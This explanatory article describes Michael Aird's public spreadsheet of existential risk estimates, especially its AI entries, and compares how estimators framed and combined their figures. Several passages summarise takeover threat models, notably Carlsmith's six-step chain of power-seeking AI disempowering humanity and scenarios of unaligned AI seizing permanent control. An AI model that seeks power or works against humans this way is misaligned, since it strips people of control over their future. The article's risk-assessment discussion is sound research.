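# Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates and its figures for AI

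## What is the database, and why did Aird make it?

The database of existential risk estimates is a public spreadsheet of the probabilities people have given for the end of humanity, or for something about as bad. Michael Aird compiled it while working for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies such risks. He announced it on 15 April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates*, a post under the name MichaelA on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. AI is one of the spreadsheet's eight categories, which also include pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Aird last updated the spreadsheet on 1 May 2023, so its AI figures are a historical record rather than a guide to current opinion.

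An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The plainest kind is extinction, for example from a pandemic that killed everyone. Humanity could also survive an existential catastrophe but be left in a condition it could never escape, such as a worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, in total or from one cause. Global catastrophe is a looser term. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, used the phrase "global catastrophic risks" for anything that seriously threatens human well-being on a global scale. A repeat of the 1918 influenza would qualify, though humanity would recover from it.

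Estimates can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional estimate is the probability that something will happen, taking into account how people are expected to respond. A conditional estimate is the probability that something will happen if a stated condition holds. By 20 May 2020, Aird's spreadsheet included both kinds from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher (Aird, 2020). Ord's unconditional estimate was about a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He broke this down into a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. The 2% is conditional, and multiplying the two (0.05 × 0.02) gives 0.001.

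### One survey from 2008

By his own later account, Aird had first heard of effective altruism less than two years before he made the database, and had been posting on the forum for under four months. He had noticed that people kept quoting the same few numbers. He bet that most readers of his post had seen an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 that came from an informal 2008 survey. Three articles by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within the movement, referred to the survey, and Aird believed it had played a part in his change of career.

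The survey came out of a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The speakers and delegates came from many disciplines, and according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page, the topics ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to comets and the long-term fate of the universe. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. For each of eight kinds of disaster, including wars, engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI, attendees gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. They also estimated the overall risk of human extinction before 2100, and the median answer was 19%.

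Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". They also suspected several biases, including unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into named parts.

Their report does not give the number of respondents, and Aird's figures differ. A footnote to his post gives 13, which he took from the appendix to a paper by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. In a talk later in 2020 he said around 15. Either number is very small for a survey that people were still citing twelve years later. With 13 answers, the median is the seventh in order of size, and it can move if one respondent changes an answer near the middle.

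### The case for a collection

Aird thought that such a slight survey had been cited so widely because the subject mattered a great deal and there was almost nothing else to cite. He expected the estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which had just come out, to be widely cited for the same reasons, perhaps for another dozen years.

He saw two kinds of harm in this. First, people had little information for some large decisions: whether to work on the long-term future at all, whether reducing existential risk was the best way to do so, and which risk to prioritize. Second, the few numbers in circulation could have too much influence. This could happen through anchoring, where a number people have already seen pulls their own estimates toward it, or through an information cascade, where people adopt a view because others hold it, so the view gains supporters but no new evidence. For example,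 five colleagues who all cite 19% are repeating the result of one survey. This influence worried Aird more because he thought the numbers might deserve little trust, since many were quick guesses about unprecedented events.

One remedy would be for everyone to work out their own estimates. Aird thought this might be ideal, but he doubted that most people could match the experts without a lot of work, though he was unsure and knew of no direct evidence. Most of his readers had also already seen somebody's numbers. So he set out to gather every estimate he could find, hoping that their anchoring effects would roughly cancel out. Readers would also see how much the estimates differed. For engineered pandemics, for example, Ord gave about a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, while James Fodor, in a forum post replying to Ord, gave a 0.0002% chance of extinction over the coming century.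 They were not estimating quite the same thing, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 15,000-fold gap.

The hope that anchors will cancel out is the weaker part of this argument. Anchors cancel out only if the estimates err in different directions, and Aird warns on the database's front sheet that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. The database can expose disagreement even if the errors don't cancel out. A reader who has seen only Ord's estimate learns from Fodor's that estimates differ, whichever is closer to the truth.

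### Four options

Aird later thought his post was too meandering and self-doubting, and preferred the version in his talk, a five-minute recording for an online effective altruism conference. In the talk, he asked what someone with a billion dollars to spend on the future should do, given how poor the estimates are, and went through four options.

One alternative to using published estimates is to hold no beliefs about which risks are more likely. Aird dismissed this as by far the worst option, since without such beliefs nobody can decide where the money should go. Another is to ignore the experts and rely on one's own view. That at least allows a decision, but ignoring experts is seldom wise, and a private guess has most of the same problems as a published one, including the lack of past extinctions to draw on.

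He was milder about the third option, which is to use words instead of numbers, such as saying that extinction through nuclear war is a remote possibility or that AI is a bigger danger than gamma-ray bursts. Aird's complaint was that such wording obscures how large the risks are. A "remote" chance could be one in a hundred or one in a billion, and only the second is safe to ignore. Two people may agree that AI is the greater risk when one means twice as great and the other a million times. The judgement behind the words is also no better founded than the judgement behind a number.

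That left the fourth option, in which people state their estimates as numbers and others take them into account. Aird intended the database to stop any single set of estimates from dominating.

In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) had already made a stronger case for describing risks in words rather than numbers than the one Aird rejected. They point out that knowing which catastrophe is more probable can be enough to choose between causes. They also describe using ranges, or words with fixed numerical meanings, as a middle option, which Aird's list leaves out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0 to 10%. They warn that a wrong or overconfident number can lead to a worse result than no number, especially where it only repeats an existing bias.

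Aird answers the first point well. Ranking risks by likelihood is enough to choose between them only when they are about equally hard to reduce. Otherwise, it matters a great deal whether one risk is twice as likely as another or a million times as likely. The warning about bad numbers is harder to answer. The database partly answers it by listing bad estimates alongside competing ones, but someone can still quote a single figure alone.

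### How the spreadsheet works

A front sheet explains the project and lists caveats. The May 2020 version also had four working sheets, and Ord's three figures for nuclear war were spread across three of them.

| Sheet | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-level estimates | Mostly unconditional probabilities of existential catastrophe or extinction | Ord: about 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 |
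| Conditional estimates | The same outcomes, given some stated condition | Ord: about 2% that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential |
| Less extreme outcomes | Events that fall short of existential catastrophe | Ord: about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next century |
| Sources left out | Sources that have, or may have, relevant numbers, with Aird's reasons for not entering them | A survey of the US public on human extinction |

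The first sheet is the core of the database. It also covers estimates of how much a danger reduces the expected value of the future, meaning the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by their probability. Aird added little to the sheet on less extreme outcomes because those estimates were easier to find elsewhere and less relevant to his concern.

The database has a separate sheet for conditional estimates, and Aird and a reader called ofer disagreed about whether these are more useful than unconditional ones. Two days after the announcement, ofer argued that unconditional estimates do not bear directly on decisions. In ofer's example, Alice tells Bob there is a 5% chance that everyone will die of some cause. Her figure already accounts for whatever Bob and everyone else will do about it, so he may dismiss her as a crank or resign himself. If she says the chance is 10%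 unless humanity takes the problem seriously, he has a reason to think about it. Aird replied that Alice can give both figures, and that the unconditional one still guides choices. He would act differently if he thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as engineered pandemics than if he thought the reverse.

Each sheet groups its entries under total risk, AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change, natural risks other than pandemics, and miscellaneous. The first sheet has an extra group for estimates of how far some action would reduce a risk. Each row gives the estimator, the date, what the person was estimating, the estimate and the source. Two more columns record whether Aird had properly read the source and whether the estimate also appears in the appendix of Beard, Rowe and Fox. The last column is for notes, including any doubts about the entry.

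Aird converted every figure to a percentage and kept the original form in brackets, so Ord's total risk appears as "~17% (~1 in 6)". A few entries are his own reconstructions, which the sources didn't state in that form. The philosopher John Leslie had written that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%, which Aird entered as a risk of extinction "at or above 30%". For an 80,000 Hours article on nuclear war, he multiplied two of the author's numbers, 2–20% and 30%, to get a loss of 0.6–6% of humanity's future potential, and noted that he might have misread the author.

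Readers could propose additions and corrections by commenting on the spreadsheet, and Aird then copied them in. He also made a template that listed the questions without any answers. He linked to it at the top of his post, ahead of the database, so that people could write down their own estimates before they saw anyone else's. He asked people who shared their estimates to say which earlier ones they had already seen.

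### What went in and what stayed out

Many of the entries came from the appendix of Beard and colleagues, a review of 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Aird found it only after he had started, and wondered for a while whether it made his own project pointless. He decided it did not, because he had never seen most of the claims in the appendix, though he had come across the 2008 survey many times. The review also came out a couple of months before Ord's book, so it lacked Ord's figures, and it left out a good deal of informal material. He could not copy the whole appendix, because Beard and colleagues use "existential risk" broadly enough to include civilisational collapse and major catastrophes linked with it, and some of their claims concern matters such as how often an asteroid of a certain size strikes the Earth. He also corrected the appendix's statement that the 2008 survey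 set no time frame for its questions about single risks. Sandberg and Bostrom's report on the survey gives the time frame as "before 2100".

His additions matter most for AI. In the May 2020 version, the appendix includes eight of the first sheet's twelve entries for total risk, but only three of its nine for AI. The other six AI entries come from Ord's book, Fodor's forum post and interviews with four AI safety researchers, some of whom were clearly thinking aloud.

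Aird described the database as a list of all the estimates he knew of, but he left some out. He excluded surveys of the general public, saying he was less interested in what the public thought, though he wondered whether to include them anyway. He also excluded numbers he believed their authors had not meant as estimates, such as one in the *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change. When another forum user, Pablo Stafforini, posted a collective forecast of when AI would reach human level, Aird kept it out of the spreadsheet because it gave a date rather than a probability of catastrophe.

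In July 2020 Stafforini also sent Aird a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*: "Personally, I now think we humans will be wiped out this century." Aird added it with some hesitation and left the estimate column blank. Taken literally, the remark implies a probability above 50%. But people who say that something will happen often mean only that others should worry about it more, and Tipler might have meant the end of civilisation rather than of the species. Aird admitted that the second doubt also applied to many of his numerical entries.

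### Later history

In May 2021, Aird commented under his post that the database might encourage hedge drift, in which a claim loses its caveats as it passes from one source to the next. He thought this could happen because the database draws attention to the numbers and away from the wording around them.

Aird reviewed the post in December 2021 for the forum's First Decade Review, in which users voted on and reviewed the most valuable writing from the movement's first ten years. He still considered it one of his most useful posts, and thought it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before, given how little work it had taken and how junior he had been. The post was not among the 14 prize winners announced in May 2022, but Aird received a total of $250 for this review and two others.

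By then he was working on a separate database of nuclear risk estimates, and from that work he had learned several ways to improve the older one. He did not plan to make the changes himself, but he offered to review a new version if someone else built it, credit that person, update his own links to point to the new version, and possibly pay for the work. The offer is still on the front sheet, which Aird last updated on 1 May 2023.

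## What do the AI entries say, and do they answer the same question?

The AI group on the database's first sheet had nine entries in May 2020 and about fifteen by June 2021. James Fodor gave the lowest single figure, 0.05%, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave the highest, 50%. The figures differ partly because the estimators had different events in mind. Aird warns on the front sheet that most entries within a category do not estimate exactly the same thing. They can cover different periods, and some concern only extinction while others include every kind of existential catastrophe.

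The table below lists 13 of the entries, roughly from lowest to highest, with the date of the earliest version known to include each. Nine come from Aird's version of 20 May 2020. Three more are in a copy of the data that NunoSempere (2021) saved in *Daily commit*, a code update of 16 March 2021. These three are by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk; and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who already had an entry. The last figure comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), and Aird mentioned the entry in a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). "Unaligned" AI means, loosely, AI whose goals conflict with what people want.

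| Estimator | Year | Event | Time limit | Figure | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, by one pathway | Next 100 years | 0.05% | May 2020 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Next century | 0.1–1% | March 2021 |
| Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong | 2015 | AI ends all human life, or civilisation collapses and never recovers | Next 100 years | 0–10% | May 2020 |
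| 2008 survey | 2008 | Human extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | May 2020 |
| Survey of machine learning researchers | 2017 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | None | 5% | May 2020 |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI that optimises against humans | None | ~5% | May 2020 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | ~5% | June 2021 |
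| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | ~10% | May 2020 |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | None | ~10% | May 2020 |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2020 | AI "is an existential risk" | None | 5–30% | March 2021 |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity does not survive AI | None | 33, 40 or 50% | May 2020 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2020 | Existential catastrophe, perhaps only from AI | This century | 33–50% | March 2021 |
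| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None | 50% | May 2020 |

By June 2021 Aird had also added his own estimate and one by Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his comment, he placed Cotra's estimate a little below the results of the 2021 survey and his own well below them. The survey's two questions had medians of 20% and 30%.

### Different questions

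Fodor's figure is low partly because it covers only one route to catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts drew heavily on Aird's work for a later table, *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, which describes this route as unaligned AI usurping humanity and establishing permanent dominance. Fodor's estimate leaves out people misusing AI and the danger from competition between powerful AI systems. Someone who agreed with him about that one route could still give a much higher figure for AI as a whole.

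Shah's 5% is also narrow, covering only "adversarial optimization against humans", in which an AI system works against people in pursuit of some goal. It would not include a dictator using obedient AI to seize power permanently.

Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated how much the failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, rather than the probability of catastrophe. A 10% loss would mean a 10% chance of failure if failure destroyed all of the future's value, but a 20% chance if it destroyed only half (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). His 10% figure therefore fits a range of probabilities from 10% upwards.

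The 2017 survey's question has no end date, and a risk over all time must be at least as large as the same risk before 2100. The question also concerns the impact of high-level machine intelligence and assumes that somebody builds it, while Ord's 10% accounts for the chance that nobody does so within the century.

Different questions can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Four of the entries are about 5%. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes before 2070 from AI that seeks power, and the 2008 attendees counted only extinction before 2100. Their figures for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI, at any date, would have been at least as high. Aird guessed that the attendees would at the time have attributed more than half of the total AI risk to extinction by superintelligent AI. If so, their figure for the broader question would have been below 10%.

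In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird pointed out that Ord never says exactly what he means by "unaligned AI". Ord's main scenario is an AI system that seizes control of the future, but his book also mentions a slow slide into a world run by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. Aird added other possibilities, such as AI that has good goals but makes a catastrophic mistake, or AI that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. He couldn't tell whether Ord's 10% estimate covered all of these. Ord might have left some out because he thought them negligible, but his list includes risks as small as a one in a billion chance of catastrophe from an exploding star. Aird suspected that several kinds of AI catastrophe contribute substantially to the risk, so he might need to worry about AI more than the 10% figure would suggest.

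Other entries depend on how Aird read a spoken remark. Shlegeris spoke of the probability of "AI-induced existential risk", and Aird took him to mean a catastrophe rather than a risk of one. Aird made the same assumption about Armstrong's 2020 remark that AI "is an existential risk" with a probability of 5–30%. AI Impacts reads that remark more literally, as the chance that AI *could* threaten humanity's survival or permanently curtail its potential. Tallinn's interview was about AI, but he may have been estimating existential risk from all causes. AI Impacts also interviewed the researcher Adam Gleave about the chance that AI "poses a significant risk of harm", but Aird left out his answer because he couldn't tell whether Gleave was estimating the harm or the risk of it. AI Impacts included the answer in its own table, at 30–40%.

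### Where people really disagree

Different questions cannot account for most of the gap. Ord and Fodor both estimated the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years, and Ord's figure of 10% is 200 times Fodor's. Even if only a fifth of Ord's figure came from the pathway Fodor considered, that would be 2%, still 40 times Fodor's estimate. Shah, whose own overall figure was half of Ord's, thought Fodor's was too low. In comments under Fodor's post, he criticised some of the inputs and gave substantially higher estimates of his own.

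Shah and Shlegeris are the easiest to compare because they appeared together on a podcast in April 2020. AI Impacts lists their answers under identical wording: 5% for Shah and 50% for Shlegeris. Two other remarks from that conversation, which Aird filed with the less extreme outcomes, help explain the difference. Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that researchers would find good alignment methods in time, cheap enough for anyone to use, and he thought Shah's figure was lower. But he expected a very bad outcome without such methods if AI advanced quickly. Shah thought there was about a 30% chance that the first thing people try will simply work, leaving no alignment problem to solve. So Shlegeris was, if anything, more hopeful than Shah about the research, but he was more pessimistic overall because he thought more depended on it.

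### Caveats and changes of mind

Several estimators warned people not to rely on their numbers. Christiano said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and added that he would give different numbers if someone asked him again. Fodor wrote that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, and that he offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Tallinn was fairly confident only that his figure had two digits. He guessed between 33% and 50% because those two numbers stood out as obvious choices.

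Ord wanted readers to take only the order of magnitude from his figures, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. Aird thought even this range implied surprising precision for such a subject. The risk from AI could be a hundred times smaller than Ord's figure, though not a hundred times larger, since that would exceed 100%.

The surveys also have problems. The report on the 2017 survey discusses whether the people who replied differed from those who did not. The respondents had published at two machine learning conferences, so they did not represent the whole field of AI. Small changes in the wording of other questions led to inconsistent predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which made Aird wonder how meaningful the respondents' predictions were.

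Some people also changed their minds. Shah's 5% was his estimate before he took other people's views into account. Aird believed that Shah raised it to about 9% later in 2020, after becoming more worried that AI might advance in a sudden jump.

Armstrong's entry has three figures because he changed his estimate during a single interview in 2014. He first gave humanity a two in three chance of surviving AI, then revised this to 50% for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general. "This number fluctuates a lot", he said. By 2020 he put the risk at 5–30%, and Aird concluded that either Armstrong had become more optimistic or at least one of the estimates did not reflect a stable belief. Armstrong's 2015 report with Pamlin makes the second explanation look more likely, because it put the risk at 0–10% only a year after the interview, though co-authors may agree on a figure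 that neither would give alone.

### Estimates with a condition attached

In May 2020 the sheet for conditional estimates had four entries on AI. One came from a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, published in 2016. Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and gave the probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean answer was 18%, far above the 5% from the 2017 survey, whose question was similar, but a minority of very high answers can pull up a mean.

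Ord's conditional entry shows how he arrived at his 10%. He explained it in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Humans control their own future, while orangutans and blackbirds do not, because humans have greater intelligence and can communicate and work together. An AI more intelligent than humanity would take away that advantage. Ord therefore split the risk into two parts:

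- There is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century.
- If they do, there is about a 20% chance that humanity does not come through the transition in charge of its future.

Multiplying the two gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. Ord defended the 50% by saying it matched the typical view of AI experts and surveys of the public. He defended the 20% by pointing to the people trying to align AI, who found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

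This breakdown lets critics say which part they reject. Someone who accepted the 50% would have to put the chance of losing control at 0.1% rather than 20% to reach Fodor's overall figure. Someone who agreed with Ord except in being certain that smarter-than-human AI would arrive this century would put the risk at 20%.

The other two entries are Shah's. He gave about a 10% chance of catastrophe without further work by longtermists, who prioritize humanity's long-term future. His unconditional figure was 5%, so he expected their work to halve the risk. He also gave about a 70% chance of catastrophe if AI's abilities advanced in a sudden jump (a "discontinuous takeoff"), though he was much less sure of this number. The 70% and 5% figures are consistent only if he thought such a jump had at most about a 7% chance of happening, since 0.07 × 0.7 is about 0.05. Aird had pieced these figures together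 from remarks that Shah may not have meant literally.

Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional, but he built it from a chain of six estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
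4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product, 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, is about 0.05. Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, worked through the same steps in 2021 and reached 77%, according to AI Impacts. His figure was about 15 times Carlsmith's original one, although both were for the same event and deadline.

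### Which kind should guide decisions?

ofer's complaint that unconditional estimates do not bear directly on decisions led to a longer exchange in the comments under *Database of existential risk estimates*. Aird agreed that the most useful figures, if they were equally accurate, would come in pairs: the risk if the effective altruism movement does nothing, and the risk if a good share of its members devote their careers to the problem. To his point that the relative size of two risks still guides choices, ofer replied that it does so only by changing what one expects to happen if nobody makes an extra effort.

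Aird was more interested in what extra effort could achieve. He thought a high unconditional risk suggested that people had probably not tried some easy ways of reducing it. He also noted that ofer's preferred wording, "There is a 10% chance we all die if humanity ignores this", is consistent with a 10% chance even if humanity does everything it can, so it too needs a second figure. ofer then suggested that their real disagreement might be about psychology, specifically how many people would persuade themselves that an unconditional estimate was nonsense.

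Another commenter asked whether the figures already assumed every possible preventive measure, in which case nobody could lower them. Aird answered that they allow only for the efforts people expect, so unexpectedly large efforts should lower the risk. Ord's main estimate also allows for expected efforts. He put total existential risk over the century at about one in six, but at about one in three if humanity carried on with business as usual. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove. He made the lower figure his main one partly because "business as usual" is hard to define.

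ofer was right that a decision depends on the difference an action makes. Nobody should devote a career to a 5% risk that no one can reduce. Shah's 10% and 5% supply such a difference, and Christiano offered another when he guessed that one more person working on AI safety could easily improve the expected value of the future by 0.005%, or about one part in 20,000. He called this number made up too. But an unconditional estimate still sets a ceiling on what extra work can achieve. On Ord's figures, further work on preventing nuclear war could remove at most 0.1 percentage points of risk over the century, while further work on AI could remove up to 10.

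### AI and the other dangers

Only Ord and the 2008 survey covered a wide range of dangers and also gave a single figure for AI.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 survey: extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | ~10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | ~3% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology | Part of "other" risks, ~2% in total | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for an accident |
| All wars | No separate figure | 4% |
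| Nuclear war | ~0.1% | 1% |
| Climate change | ~0.1% | No figure |
| Natural pandemics | ~0.01% | 0.05% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | ~3% | No figure |
| Total | ~17% | 19% |

The totals are close, but AI makes up much more of Ord's, about 60%. Ord thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the 2008 attendees thought it was five times as dangerous. They also thought AI was no more dangerous than weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In Ord's list, nanotechnology, permanent dystopias, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments have a combined risk of 2%.

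The attendees also expected that an AI disaster would be unusually deadly. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's report, their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a million people before 2100 was 10%, compared with 30% for nuclear war. For at least a billion deaths, the medians were 5% for AI and 10% for nuclear war. AI had the higher median only for extinction, at 5% compared with 1%.

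Fodor gave the lowest figure for AI, 0.05%, but it is still 250 times his figure for engineered pandemics. Ord's figure for AI is only about three times his figure for pandemics, though Fodor's pandemic figure covers only extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.01% for nanotechnology and 0–10% for AI, a range so wide that AI could rank far above the other two or, at zero, below them.

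## How far can the estimates be trusted or combined?

In his 2020 talk, Aird gave six reasons to doubt estimates of existential risk. Adding entries to the database helps with some of these problems, but not with the most basic one, the lack of directly relevant data. Humanity has never gone extinct or permanently collapsed, so there are no past cases to count. The record of smaller disasters may also mislead. Beard and colleagues explain that people can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist, so some of the worst kinds of event would be missing from history however likely they were.

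A longer list of estimates would not show how accurate long-range forecasts are, either. Aird cited work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, who found that experts' forecasts are often unreliable even for events a few years away. There is little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over a century, and no one could confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

Many of the figures are quick guesses. More guesses would add little, but people could add estimates worked out in detail, like Carlsmith's six-step estimate. It is also often unclear what someone was estimating, and new entries help with this only if people answer the same clearly worded question. In a September 2020 comment under *Database of existential risk estimates*, a forum user called amandango asked for more consistent questions. Aird agreed but thought clearer questions should come first.

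The people who publish estimates also tend to worry about existential risk more than most, since someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to put a number on it. The biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a related criticism of the 2008 survey, which did not adjust for differences between the people who answered and those who did not. Adding estimates from less worried people could correct this bias, and Aird knew of some such estimates. In one survey he left out, 395 people in the United States gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction within 100 years. That is less than a third of Ord's 17% for existential catastrophe, though extinction is a narrower event and the public has no special knowledge of it.

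Many estimators have worked together or read one another's figures. This weakens the usual case for averaging, which is that independent errors tend to cancel out. If eight people's errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of their average is about 35% of one person's (1/√8). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 75%, and adding more people can't bring it below about 71%. New estimates therefore help most when people make them before looking at the existing ones.

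### Better methods

Beard and colleagues compared ten methods of quantifying existential risks and found no single best one. They rated each method from "very low" to "high" on how well it uses the limited evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it and how useful its results are for policy.

The doomsday argument, for example, is easy to use but scores "very low" on everything else. It assumes that people alive today are at no special point in human history. If so, they are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live, and the number of people still to come is unlikely to be more than 19 times the number born so far. Different versions have put the chance of human extinction at anything from less than 2.5% within 5,100 years to 20% within a century.

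Estimates can vary even more when a risk is broken into steps, although this method looks more objective. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that safety measures then fail. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, and breaking the risk into steps gives no way to tell which of them is right.

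Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured expert elicitation (formal procedures for collecting experts' judgements), especially the Delphi technique. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over several rounds. The organisers can choose people with varied views, ask everyone the same question and collect first answers before anyone sees the others, which would deal with several of Aird's complaints but would not supply the missing data.

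Aird was also interested in a method that Beard and colleagues took from Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, in which people state how much each piece of evidence affects their view. Someone might decide that human adaptability counts 30% towards humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% against, leaving the other 60% open. A formula then combines these judgments. If two people rely on the same fact, others can see that and avoid counting it twice.

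Better methods help only if people use the results, and Beard and colleagues found that researchers often cited figures from methods that had been applied poorly, even when sounder estimates existed.

### When does a decision need a number?

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He split the probability into the chance that a disaster begins and the chance that it becomes severe enough to count as existential, as Ord had done for nuclear war. He also found that easier methods tend to give worse estimates.

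Baum doubted that estimating the probability is always worthwhile, because decisions only sometimes depend on it. For instance, a cheap safeguard with no drawbacks is worth having whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The probability matters more when a measure is expensive, or when it reduces one danger but increases another. Baum wanted analysts to start from real decisions rather than treat the estimates as an academic exercise. Aird's imaginary billionaire does need estimates to decide, because a dollar spent on AI risk cannot also go towards preventing pandemics.

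Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but argued that researchers in the field could easily do better on both. They also stressed that the right kind of estimate depends on the context of its use.

### Averaging eight estimates

Combining the entries involves converting them to a common period. In a copy of Aird's May 2020 spreadsheet, an unnamed annotator added columns that convert eight estimates of total risk to a period of one century. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Michael Dickens, 2020) also uses Aird's database and converts published estimates to annual probabilities, but nothing in the essay connects Dickens with the copy.

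| Estimator | Event | Original figure | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | Existential catastrophe this century | 1% | 1.25% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | No living humans on Earth in 2100 | 1% (median) | 1.25% |
| John Leslie | Extinction within five centuries | At or above 30% | 6.89% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | ~17% | 17% |
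| Fergus Simpson, cosmologist | "Global catastrophic risk" | 0.2% a year | 18.14% |
| 2008 survey | Extinction before 2100 | 19% | 20.47% |
| Willard Wells, physicist | Extinction | 0.3–0.4% a year | 29.57% |
| Martin Rees, astronomer | Present civilisation does not survive to 2100 | 50% | 51.06% |

If *p* is the probability over *n* years and the risk is spread evenly, the probability over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*n*). For example, Leslie's 30% over 500 years means a 70% chance of survival. That is a 93.11% chance of surviving each century (0.7^(1/5)), or a risk of 6.89% per century.

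The formula holds only if the risk is the same every year, and many people who worry about existential risk don't believe it is. According to Dickens, the most common view among effective altruists who focus on the long term is that the risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through a critical period. If all of Leslie's 30% risk came in the first century, the converted figure would be 30% rather than 6.89%.

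Dickens thought a high constant risk implausible. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have only a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although it has already lasted about 200,000. Aird replied in *Some additional thoughts on existential and extinction risk*, a comment under the essay, that nobody expects humanity to last that long at such a rate. If the rate never fell, extinction would become very likely well before then.

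A constant rate is an especially poor assumption for AI, because much of the danger depends on when people build very capable systems. At a constant rate, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 becomes about 10% over a century, the same as Ord's figure for unaligned AI. This match doesn't show that the two agree, because it depends on assuming that the risk continues after 2070 at the average rate of the decades before it.

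The annotated copy gives a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6% for the eight converted figures. The geometric mean of the odds, another common average, is equivalent to a probability of about 11%. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Multiplying the eight odds together and taking the eighth root gives about 0.125, which is a probability of about 11%.

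Rees's 51% makes up more than a third of the sum of the eight estimates and raises their mean from 13.5% to 18.2%. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that five of the eight estimates are below it.

The median is halfway between Ord's figure and Simpson's, and it does not depend on how far away the others are. It therefore does not show that a quarter of the estimates are close to 1%.

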